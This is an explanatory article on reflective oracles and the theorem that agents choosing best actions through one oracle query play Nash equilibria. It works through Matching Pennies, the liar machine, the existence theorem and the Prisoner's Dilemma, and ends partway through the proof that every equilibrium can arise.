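# How agents that consult a reflective oracle come to play Nash equilibria

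## Players who predict each other, and the oracle that lets them

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what computer programs will probably do. Programs can consult it while they run, and its answers are true even for programs that consult the same oracle, including the one asking. The idea matters mainly in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one decision-maker's best choice depends on the choices of others. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved in *Reflective Oracles* that agents who use such an oracle to choose their best actions against one another play a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in a game, and that every Nash equilibrium can arise this way.

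Decision theory usually assumes a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who may be unsure which of several possible worlds is the real one but can deduce exactly what each available action would bring about in each of them. Nobody actually reasons like this, but the simplification has served statistics and economics well, and it causes little trouble when there is only one decision-maker. When two such reasoners share a world, however, each has to deduce what the other will do, and the assumption can then lead to a contradiction, however much computing power they have.

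### Matching Pennies

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) defines these games with at least two players, finite lists of players and actions, and real-number payoffs that measure utility, meaning how much a player values the outcome. Each player chooses once, without first seeing the others' choices.

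Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that causes difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins it if they differ. Each cell in the table lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

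A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. If the first player plays heads, the second player's best response is tails. The first player's best response to tails is tails, the second player's best response to that is heads, and the first player's best response to heads is heads, so the cycle repeats. No pair of definite choices is stable, because in every cell of the table the losing player would have won by switching.

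Game theory avoids this circular reasoning by letting players randomise. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed strategy is any probability distribution over the actions. Suppose the second player plays heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by playing heads and with probability 1 − q by playing tails. Heads is the only best response if q is above one half, and tails is the only best response if q is below one half. If q is exactly one half, both actions and any mixture of them are equally good.

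A Nash equilibrium is a combination of independently chosen strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads with probability one half. If the second player's probability of heads, q, were above one half, the first player would have to play heads for certain. The second player would then have to play tails for certain, making q zero, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases in which either player's probability differs from one half fail in the same way. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

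At equilibrium, neither player gains anything by flipping a fair coin, since playing heads would do just as well. The fair odds matter only because the opponent could exploit any other odds.

### Two programs that know each other's source code

Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the world before play begins, including the other's source code. A theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can write programs that have access to each other's source code and their own. Ordinary Turing machines are deterministic, so the starting state determines whether each player plays heads or tails.

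One program can try to predict another by running its code. This works against a simple opponent, but if the opponent uses the same method, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and the simulation never finishes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find the same regress in a scene from *The Princess Bride* that is a version of Matching Pennies. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by speculating about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

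In some games, players can predict each other without looping if they use a method other than simulation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs. Each searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one, without ever running the opponent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs will find their proofs if they have enough power to search, so both cooperate.

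When two programs each play Matching Pennies to win, at least one must predict the other wrongly or fail to reach an answer, whatever method they use. Suppose both predicted correctly and acted on their predictions. If the first played heads, the second would foresee this and play tails. The first would foresee that and play tails, which contradicts its playing heads. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. The cooperating programs avoid this problem because their game has a cell that satisfies both programs' rules at once, and Matching Pennies has no such cell.

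The economist Ken Binmore had described the difficulty nearly three decades earlier. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined a game that begins with the players exchanging Gödel numbers, which encode each machine's complete design. A perfectly rational machine should then predict its opponents perfectly, and a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, can do that. But according to the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, it cannot predict their moves without error while also playing against them. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

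Binmore thought that assuming an opponent thinks like oneself was too weak a substitute for predicting the opponent. In another passage, which Barasz and colleagues reproduce, he compares players who make this assumption to a Bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was nevertheless correct. A rational player should be able to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, and to do that it has to consider other hypotheses about how opponents reason.

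The same requirement means that the programs can't avoid the problem by ignoring each other's code and flipping fair coins. Two programs that do this play the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, but neither predicts its opponent. Against an opponent that always plays heads, a first player that flips a coin wins only half the time, when it could win every time. A program that can flip coins but still tries to work out its opponent's odds by simulation gets stuck in the same loop as before.

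More computing power of the usual kind does not help either. Logicians often study programs that can consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given ordinary program ever stops. No ordinary program can determine this in general. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary opponent that plays a definite action. It writes a program that runs the opponent and stops only if the opponent plays heads, then asks the oracle whether that program stops. But if the opponent also has a halting oracle, it is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle cannot answer the question. A stronger oracle covers machines with a halting oracle, but not machines with the stronger oracle itself. The same limit applies to every further oracle in this series, so none lets evenly matched players predict each other this way.

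No deterministic oracle can predict every machine that has access to it. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) shows why by describing a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself will output heads or tails, then outputs the opposite of the answer. This kind of argument, called diagonalization, also limits AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI can consider any computable hypothesis about its surroundings but is not itself computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI.

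### Players as special objects

Classical game theory avoids these difficulties by using mixed strategies, but Fallenstein and colleagues object that its description of a situation begins with an explicit list of the players. The world has no such list, only physical objects that obey physical laws, and the objects that make decisions are not fundamentally different from rocks or clouds. An agent in such a world has beliefs about its surroundings, which include its opponents. Ideally, the agent would reason about an opponent the same way it reasons about the weather, and equilibrium play would follow without a separate rule for players.

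The complaint has more force against the different standards that classical theory applies to nature and to people than against its list of players, since every model has to describe what is in it. A rational agent deals with nature by holding beliefs and maximising expected utility, but when it faces other players, the theory assumes that everyone settles on an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this assumption is not a principle of Bayesian rationality, because it leaves unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium strategy. Deriving equilibrium from ordinary decision theory would remove the double standard, but it requires agents who can hold correct beliefs about a world that contains other agents as capable as they are, which Binmore's argument seems to rule out.

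It does so only for deterministic machines. If a machine's action is random, a perfect prediction of it is a probability. A probability of one half is much harder for the machine to prove wrong than a prediction of heads, which it can prove wrong by playing tails.

### Oracle machines and queries

Fallenstein and colleagues begin with probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines with two extra instructions. One flips a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability the program specifies. The other queries an oracle, O, which returns 0 or 1. The oracle's answer may be random.

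The questions all have one form. A query (M, p) asks whether the machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1 and M runs with access to the same oracle O. For the moment M must be a machine that halts with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 to (M, p) with certainty;
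- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 to (M, p) with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1, answer 0, or choose between them at random with any odds. An answer of 1 therefore guarantees only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 guarantees only that it is at most p. Both guarantees hold when the probability equals p, so neither answer is false in that case.

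These conditions constrain all of the oracle's answers together, without giving a procedure for finding them. M may call O, so the probability that M returns 1 can depend on O's answers. Changing the answer to one query can therefore change what many machines do, and with it the correct answers to queries about those machines. An oracle is reflective when its answers are correct about machines that use those same answers.

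Each call to the oracle is independent, so a program that repeats a query on which the oracle randomises gets a series of independent coin flips. An oracle is therefore completely described by the probability, for each query, that it answers 1. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) still uses this definition, with fresh randomness for every call and an oracle that may randomise only at the boundary.

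Although the oracle returns a single bit, a program can use it repeatedly to measure a probability to any precision. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 1/3. When asked whether this probability exceeds 1/2, the oracle answers 0; for 1/4, it answers 1; for 3/8, 0; and for 5/16, 1. These four answers place the probability between 0.3125 and 0.375, and each further question halves the interval. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the search always converges to the right value. If a threshold equals that value, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves the value at an end of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it. The program can never confirm in finitely many steps that a probability is exactly 1/2, and this limitation keeps the construction consistent.

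The 2015 paper also adapts the conditions to machines that may run forever. It keeps the first condition and changes the second so that O answers 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Definitions differ on the gap between them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) places no constraint on the oracle's answers there. Wyeth and colleagues, and Kusum after them, require a single crossover point in the gap, below which the oracle always answers 1 and above which it always answers 0.

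Either way, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to one output or the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this a conceptual drawback when the oracle is used to average the predictions of all possible programs, because programs that produce nothing then contribute arbitrary amounts to the average. It proposes an alternative oracle that leaves the missing probability out, but this requires all agents to share one prior and limits each to a bounded number of oracle calls per action. The issue hardly arises for the theorem about games, because its agents each call the oracle once and stop.

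### The liar machine

The obvious test for any such oracle is a program that asks about itself and does the opposite. Let M be the machine that puts the query (M, 1/2) and returns 1 minus the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

M returns 0 if the oracle answers that M probably returns 1, and returns 1 if the oracle answers that it probably does not. A deterministic oracle has no correct answer to give, for the same reason Fallenstein gave in the heads-and-tails example.

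Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The machine reverses the answer, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is greater than one half, the first reflection condition requires x to be 1, which makes 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x is less than one half, the second condition requires x to be 0, which makes 1 − x equal to 1, also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. The machine then returns 1 exactly half the time, and neither condition applies at that boundary, so the oracle may answer at random with even odds. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't mention fair coins, but Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with probability one half.

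The same three steps work for thresholds other than one half. If a machine reverses the oracle's answer to the query "do I return 1 with probability greater than 1/3?", the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3.

A more elaborate machine could be designed to detect the oracle's randomising. It makes the query (M, 1/2) about itself twice and returns 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, and the two calls are independent, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x². As before, an answer given with certainty would be wrong, so 1 − x² must equal 1/2, which makes x about 0.707. With a hundred calls, x rises to about 0.993, so that all hundred answers are 1 exactly half the time.

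Continuity prevents any of these machines from contradicting the oracle. As the oracle's answer probability moves from 0 to 1, the machine's chance of returning 1 moves continuously from one end of the scale to the other, so at some point it equals exactly one half. At that threshold, the oracle is free to randomize its answer with the probability required. The liar machine is in effect a Matching Pennies player who wins by mismatching a prediction of its own move, and the oracle's answer has the equilibrium odds. Some other queries have several consistent answers, which matters later for which equilibrium agents play.

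### The existence theorem

One self-defeating query is easy to satisfy. A reflective oracle has to satisfy infinitely many at once, about machines that call the oracle on queries about other machines, which call it on queries about the first. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible. Their theorem has two parts:

1. There is a reflective oracle.
2. For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that meets the reflection conditions for every query in R and gives the same answers as O, with the same probabilities, to every query outside R.

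The first part follows from the second when R is the set of all queries. By the second part, we can fix any answers outside R and still find truthful answers inside it. For example, let O answer 0 to everything, and let R contain only the liar machine's query. Then O′ answers that query with a fair coin and still answers 0 to all the others, even where 0 is false, because the theorem guarantees truthful answers only inside R. The theorem is useful because it lets us choose certain answers first and build an oracle around them. The proof that every equilibrium can occur uses this method.

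The proof that a reflective oracle exists is a fixed-point argument. Each assignment of answer probabilities to queries determines how machines would behave, and that behaviour determines which assignments would be truthful about it. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that some assignment is truthful about the behaviour it produces, which makes it a reflective oracle.

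Such an argument shows that an oracle exists without producing one. Leike and colleagues describe the 2015 proof as non-constructive and dependent on the axiom of choice. They instead construct an algorithm that works through ever longer lists of queries with ever finer approximate answers. Its guesses converge to a reflective oracle, but the algorithm gives no measure of how close they are at any point. An oracle that can be approximated this way is called limit-computable. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright.

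The same result separates reflective oracles from the halting oracles that proved useless earlier. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can reliably decide halting by consulting whatever reflective oracle it is given, even though these oracles make true statements about what programs output. Suppose a machine could. A program running with the limit-computable oracle could then use those halting decisions to calculate how the oracle would answer a query about that same program, without making the query. It would only need to calculate the probability of each answer to within one third, and could then return the opposite of the likelier one. Because the program would use no randomness, its output would be certain. The oracle's answer would then have to be certain too, and the program would contradict it. The oracle's freedom to randomise removes just enough information to prevent this.

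### Where the idea came from

The approach grew out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and discussions on its online forum. On 15 November 2014 Fallenstein posted the essay on truth predicates that contains the heads-and-tails machine. A truth predicate is a formula that picks out the true sentences of a language, and Alfred Tarski had shown that no sufficiently rich language can contain its own. Fallenstein's proposed substitute takes two sentences that cannot both be true. Its value is 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. The sentences must also meet a topological condition, which in effect requires a true sentence to stay true under small enough changes in the substitute.

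If the first sentence is "the probability is less than p" and the second is "the probability is greater than p", the result is essentially a reflective oracle, which is free to choose its answer when the probability equals p because neither sentence holds. Fallenstein acknowledged that the idea came from game theory and wanted to avoid diagonalization the way mixed strategies do. Fallenstein used Kakutani's theorem to prove existence and promised to show later that agents with enough knowledge of each other would play Nash equilibria.

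In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano praised the model but doubted that many people would follow it in the language of set theory. Christiano suggested using an oracle for probabilistic Turing machines instead. The idea came from conversations with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013, and Christiano and Jessica Taylor had worked it out that April. Given a machine and a whole number n, this oracle would estimate the machine's output probability to within 1/n. The later oracle answers threshold questions, which suit game theory better because a player choosing between two actions needs to know which is better, however small the difference.

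Fallenstein took up the suggestion, and several variants followed within weeks. Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, describes an early one in which the oracle answered 0 about any program that might fail to halt under some oracle. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, replaced that rule in January with the looser treatment of non-halting machines, which made it simpler to define predictors that consider every possible program. On 6 February Taylor (2015), in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, posted a draft paper written with Fallenstein on the link to equilibria and credited Christiano's comment for the form of the oracle. The draft became the 2015 paper, with Christiano as third author. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced it alongside a companion paper by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor, which gave AIXI a reflective oracle so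 it could model worlds containing reasoners as powerful as itself.

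## Choosing the best action with one question to the oracle

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose its best action with a very short program. It asks the oracle about a machine that compares two actions, then takes the action the answer indicates. Designing the machine is most of the work.

### The world program

Fallenstein and colleagues simulate the agent's environment with a world program, W, a probabilistic oracle machine that returns a description of what happened. They assume that such a machine can simulate the laws of physics using the same oracle as the agent. For example, the world could be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to local rules, with the agent occupying some of the cells.

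The agent may be unsure which world it is in, so W first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random, with the probability the agent assigns to it, and then simulates the world that hypothesis describes. The randomness in W's output therefore comes from both the agent's uncertainty and chance events in the world.

The agent's decision procedure, A, is a program that W runs as part of the simulation. In the paper's example, W returns $20 if A returns 0 and $15 otherwise.

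To compare its actions, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each one. Another program, W_A(a), runs the same world with the agent's output replaced by a. If the agent is a robot in the cellular automaton, W_A(a) overwrites the signal that leaves the robot's decision-making component. Replacing the output in this way encodes causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15. W_A must give the same result as W for the action the agent actually takes, so W = W_A(A).

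A utility function, u, assigns a rational number between 0 and 1 to every possible outcome. Restricting utilities to this range loses nothing, because rescaling them all in the same way never changes which action is best. For example, if the agent values money in proportion to the amount, and $0 has a utility of 0 and $20 has a utility of 1, then $15 has a utility of 0.75. The construction also assumes that W_A(0) and W_A(1) halt with probability 1 and return one of the possible outcomes.

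Let U(a) be the expected utility of action a, which is the average of u(W_A(a)) over the randomness in the world program. The agent should return 1 if U(1) is greater than U(0), and 0 if U(1) is smaller. If they are equal, it may return either, or choose at random.

### Why the agent can't just run the world program

In the $20 world, the agent could run W_A(0) and W_A(1) and compare the results. This fails if the world contains another agent that works the same way, because the two would simulate each other endlessly and neither would obtain a sample.

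Even if the runs did finish, averaging the utilities from a finite number of them would give only an estimate, so the agent would sometimes choose the worse of two actions that are nearly equal in value.

### The comparison machine

Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that the agent asks about but never runs:

E = flip((u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1) / 2)

Here flip(p) returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. E runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each and subtracts the utility of the second outcome from that of the first. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability, which is one half when the utilities are equal. Since the utilities are rational, this probability is rational too, and an oracle machine can flip a coin with exactly those odds. The flip also allows the oracle to be queried about E, because a query must concern a machine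 that returns 0 or 1, while a world program may return an outcome such as "$20".

The whole agent is then one query:

A = O(E, 1/2)

In the $20 world, E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. This is less than one half, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0 and receives $20. If the payoffs were swapped, the probability would be 0.625, so the oracle would answer 1 and the agent would again receive $20.

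A single run of E is poor evidence about which action is better. In the original $20 world, E returns 1 in 37.5% of runs, even though action 1 is worse. But the oracle's answer depends on the probability that E returns 1, which reflects the expected utilities even when the outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the $20 offer is a bluff and action 0 pays nothing. Action 1 pays $15 either way. In 70% of runs, E flips a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.375, as before. In the other 30%, action 0 has zero utility, so the coin gives 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. E therefore returns 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 0.875 = 0.525, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $15. This is the right choice because action 1 has an expected utility of 0.75, while action 0 has only 0.7.

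### The theorem

By Theorem 3.1 of the 2015 paper, the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2) if and only if A returns a utility-maximising action. An oracle is reflective on a query if it meets the two reflection conditions for that query, regardless of how it answers others.

1. If a run of E finds utility x for action 1 and utility y for action 0, it returns 1 with probability (x − y + 1) / 2. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so over all runs E returns 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2.
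2. This probability is greater than one half exactly when U(1) > U(0), less than one half exactly when U(1) < U(0), and equal to one half exactly when the two are tied.
3. For A to maximise expected utility, it must return 1 with certainty if U(1) > U(0) and 0 with certainty if U(1) < U(0). A tie places no restriction on it.
4. A returns whatever the oracle answers to (E, 1/2). By step 2, the requirements in step 3 therefore say that the oracle must answer 1 with certainty if E returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and 0 with certainty if that probability is less than one half. These are exactly the reflection conditions for the query.

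Each step replaces one statement with an equivalent one, so the converse also holds. If the agent chooses correctly, the oracle must be reflective on this query. For example, suppose an oracle answers 0 to everything. In the original $20 world, 0 is the correct answer to (E, 1/2), and the agent takes the $20. With the payoffs swapped, 0 is the wrong answer, and the agent takes the $15.

If other agents predict A, the expected utilities may depend on the oracle's answer. The theorem allows for this because U(0) and U(1) are the expected utilities under the answers the oracle actually gives. The separate existence theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist.

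Fallenstein sketched an early version of the agent slightly before the oracle it now uses, in the November 2014 essay on truth predicates. That version asked about two sentences, one stating that the first action has strictly higher expected utility and the other that the second does. E expresses both sentences through a single probability, which is below one half when action 0 is better and above one half when action 1 is better.

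### Why estimates fail on ties

A more obvious way for the agent to choose is to estimate U(0) and U(1) until it knows which is larger. It can do this without running the world program, because repeated queries to the oracle can measure any probability to any precision. Wyeth and colleagues call this a natural guess and point out that it doesn't deal with ties. The intervals around the two estimates eventually separate if the utilities differ, but if the utilities are equal, the intervals overlap at every level of precision and the agent never stops querying.

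If the agent estimates utilities only to a fixed precision, it stops but can choose the wrong action. If each estimate may be off by 0.01, utilities of 0.750 and 0.755 can look the same or appear in the wrong order. A finer limit only shrinks the differences that the agent misses. Because the best action switches abruptly from 0 to 1 as U(1) passes U(0), even the smallest error near that point can reverse the choice.

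The single query avoids this because the oracle's answer changes at the same point as the best action. If the utilities differ at all, E's probability is strictly above or below one half, and the oracle must give the corresponding answer. If they are equal, the oracle still answers, but it may answer either way, and both actions are equally good. The agent can therefore choose a best action without ever finding out whether there was a tie.

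Ties matter because mixed equilibria depend on them. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff for each player, so an agent that waited for its estimates of the two payoffs to differ would never move.

A fixed rule, such as always taking action 0 when there is a tie, cannot work for everyone. Two players who followed such rules would each make a definite choice, and in Matching Pennies one of them would always gain by switching. Leike and colleagues note that an optimal policy without randomness always exists, but that a machine with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute it.

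Agents that rely on estimates can still come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* considers agents with limited computing resources that try to predict each other. If they always choose the action that looks best, they reach a bounded version of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is the best response available within certain resource limits, up to an error that shrinks towards zero. The post obtains a similar result for agents that only favour better actions instead of always taking the best one, but these agents maximise a quantity that includes a bonus for randomness. Reflective-oracle agents avoid the error term because they can ask the oracle an exact question.

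### More actions and longer decisions

An agent with more than two actions can compare them in turn. It compares action 0 with action 1, then compares the winner with action 2, and so on until it has tried every action. Each comparison between a current best action i and a new action j uses its own machine:

E_ij = flip((u(W_A(j)) − u(W_A(i)) + 1) / 2)

If the oracle answers 1 to (E_ij, 1/2), the agent switches to j, and otherwise it keeps i. Suppose the $20 world also offers an action 2 that pays $18, for a utility of 0.9. The agent keeps action 0 after the first comparison, as before. In the second comparison, the machine returns 1 with probability (0.9 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.45, which is below 1/2, so the agent keeps action 0 again and takes the $20.

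After each comparison, the agent keeps an action at least as good as every action it has compared so far, so the one it keeps after the last comparison is a best action. If two actions tie, either answer leaves the agent with an equally good action. With n actions the agent needs n − 1 queries, and because every comparison is exact, small errors can't build up.

Leike and colleagues use the same comparison for an agent that makes a long series of decisions and receives a reward after each one. They replace the utility of a single outcome with the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and chooses optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To choose between actions a and b, the agent asks the oracle whether a machine returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The machine returns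 1 with probability (1 + V(a) − V(b))/2, where V(a) and V(b) are the values of the two actions.

That machine is harder to build than E, because simulating one future isn't enough to find the value of choosing optimally in all of them. But the machine can estimate this value to any precision by looking far enough ahead, since later rewards can add at most a small, known amount. It must then return 1 with a probability it can only approximate. One way to do this is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, while improving the estimate of the probability, until it is clear which is larger. The machine returns 1 if the random number is smaller. Wyeth and colleagues use a sampling procedure of this kind.

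Estimates are good enough for the coin because the machine compares the required probability with a random number. The two have zero probability of being exactly equal, so with probability 1 the machine eventually stops. Estimates were not good enough for the agent's decision because it compares a probability with a fixed value, one half, and those two can be exactly equal.

### An agent that always halts

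With two actions, the agent makes one call to the oracle and returns the answer, so it always halts. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a world program can therefore run such agents safely. If the rest of the simulation halts, adding any finite number of these agents cannot stop it from halting. This matters because the theorem requires W_A(0) and W_A(1) to halt with probability 1. Agents with more actions also always halt, since they make a fixed number of calls.

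In Matching Pennies, the first player asks the oracle about its comparison machine. If someone ran that machine, it would run the second player, which would make its own single query and return heads or tails. The simulation would end there, because the second player never runs a comparison machine or a world program.

The players' source code is still circular, because each player's query describes a machine that includes the other player. Kleene's theorem allows programs to refer to each other this way, and the circularity doesn't cause endless computation because neither player runs the machine it describes. But the correct answer to each player's query depends on the answer to the other's, so the oracle has to get both right at once.

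## Why best responders play a Nash equilibrium, and why every equilibrium can occur

An agent that asks a reflective oracle about its comparison machine chooses a best action, even if its world contains other agents that choose the same way. When several of these agents share a world, each plays a best response to the rest, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.1 of the 2015 paper. The proof is short because most of it follows from the theorem about a single agent. The argument also works in reverse, so for every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle under which the agents play it.

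### Several agents in one world

Suppose the world contains n agents, A_1 to A_n, each of which returns 0 or 1. A machine F takes their outputs, simulates everything else and returns the outcome:

W = F(A_1, ..., A_n)

To find out what would happen if agent i took action a_i, we replace that agent's output and leave the other agents' programs in place:

W_i(a_i) = F(A_1, ..., A_{i−1}, a_i, A_{i+1}, ..., A_n)

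With two agents, W_1(0) is F(0, A_2) and W_2(0) is F(A_1, 0). Each agent has its own utility function u_i, again with rational values between 0 and 1. The comparison machines and the agents have the same form as before:

E_i = flip((u_i(W_i(1)) − u_i(W_i(0)) + 1) / 2)

A_i = O(E_i, 1/2)

Nothing in these formulas is specific to opponents. E_1 would run A_2 just as it would run a simulation of the weather.

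### How the programs refer to each other

If A_1 and A_2 each had to include a full copy of the other's source code, both programs would be infinitely long. Kleene's second recursion theorem (1938) avoids this by letting a program use its own source code without storing a complete copy of it.

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis gives the modern statement and a one-line proof in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. In its simplest form, the theorem is that for any computable function f that takes a program and an input, there is a program z that returns f(z, x) when run on input x. This means z can do anything it could have done if given its own source code.

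To prove this, let S(e, y) be the program e with its first input fixed to y. Let e be the program that takes inputs m and x and computes f(S(m, m), x), and let z be S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on e and x, which computes f(S(e, e), x), which is f(z, x). The same theorem yields a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and prints its own code.

The agents also need each other's code. Wyeth and colleagues get n mutually referring programs from a single program that takes a player's number as input. For agents that make one query, such a program would do the following when given the number i:

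1. It obtains its own source code by Kleene's theorem.
2. It writes out the code of every agent A_j, which is its own code with the number j filled in.
3. It uses these programs to write out the code of E_i.
4. It puts the query (E_i, 1/2) to the oracle and returns the answer.

Agent i is this program with i filled in. The second and third steps only produce text, so they finish. The fourth step queries the oracle about E_i without running it.

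### The theorem and its proof

A fixed oracle O, together with F and the utility functions, determines a normal-form game in which each of the n players has two actions. If the players choose actions a_1, ..., a_n, player i's payoff is the expected value of u_i(F(a_1, ..., a_n)) over any randomness in F.

The oracle also determines a mixed strategy for each player. Let s_i be the probability that A_i returns 1, which is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (E_i, 1/2). By Theorem 4.1, the strategies s_1 to s_n form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E_1, 1/2) to (E_n, 1/2).

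Each agent's action comes from its own call to the oracle, and separate calls are independent. For example, if two agents return 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the probability that both return 1 is 0.1. Let U_i(a_i) be the expected utility of W_i(a_i). Because the calls are independent, U_i(a_i) equals player i's expected payoff from playing a_i against the others' mixed strategies.

The next step is to work out which mixed strategies are best responses. Player i's expected payoff from the strategy s_i is

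s_i × U_i(1) + (1 − s_i) × U_i(0)

This is a weighted average of the payoffs from the two actions. Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines payoffs for mixed strategies in this way, so that they are linear in each player's own probabilities. A weighted average equals the larger of two different numbers only if all the weight is on the larger one. So s_i is a best response exactly when it meets this condition:

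- if U_i(1) > U_i(0), then s_i = 1;
- if U_i(1) < U_i(0), then s_i = 0;
- if the two are equal, s_i can be anything.

By the single-agent theorem, the oracle is reflective on (E_i, 1/2) exactly when A_i returns an action with the highest expected utility, that is, when s_i meets this condition.

Both directions of the theorem now follow. If the oracle is reflective on all n queries, every s_i meets the condition, so every player plays a best response and the strategies form an equilibrium. Conversely, if the strategies form an equilibrium, every s_i is a best response and meets the condition, so the oracle is reflective on all n queries.

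With one agent, the theorem reduces to the earlier result about a single decision, because an equilibrium of a one-player game is an optimal choice. With more agents, the theorem and the existence of reflective oracles together imply that all these games have equilibria. Nash had already proved this, and the proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same kind of fixed-point argument, so the theorem does not give a simpler way to prove his result.

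### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let action 0 be cooperation and action 1 defection, and scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

F returns the pair of actions, and each player's utility function maps that pair to the player's payoff in the table. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1/3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1/3 in both cases, so the first player's comparison machine returns 1 with probability (1/3 + 1) / 2 = 2/3, whatever the second player's strategy.

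Since 2/3 is greater than 1/2, a reflective oracle must answer 1 to the first player's query, and the same calculation applies to the second player. Both defect and get 1/3, although each would have got 2/3 if both had cooperated.

If an oracle answered 0 to both queries, both players would cooperate, but both answers would be false, because each comparison machine would still return 1 with probability 2/3. No reflective oracle can make these agents both cooperate, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The proof-searching programs of Barasz and colleagues do cooperate in this game, but they follow a different rule from best responders, which evaluate each of their actions while holding the opponent's program fixed.

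### Finding an oracle for every equilibrium

The theorem shows that every reflective oracle produces an equilibrium. To show that every equilibrium comes from a reflective oracle, take any game in which each player has two actions and the payoffs are rational, and rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Let s_1 to s_n be any equilibrium of the game. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, let F return the list of actions, and let each utility function look up the payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues then combine Theorem 4.1 with part (ii) of the existence theorem, which lets us fix some of an oracle's answers and find truthful answers to the rest.

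1. Choose an oracle O that answers 1 to each comparison query (E_i, 1/2) with probability s_i. Its other answers can be anything, for example always 0.
2. Let R be the set of all queries except these n. By the existence theorem, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O to the n comparison queries.
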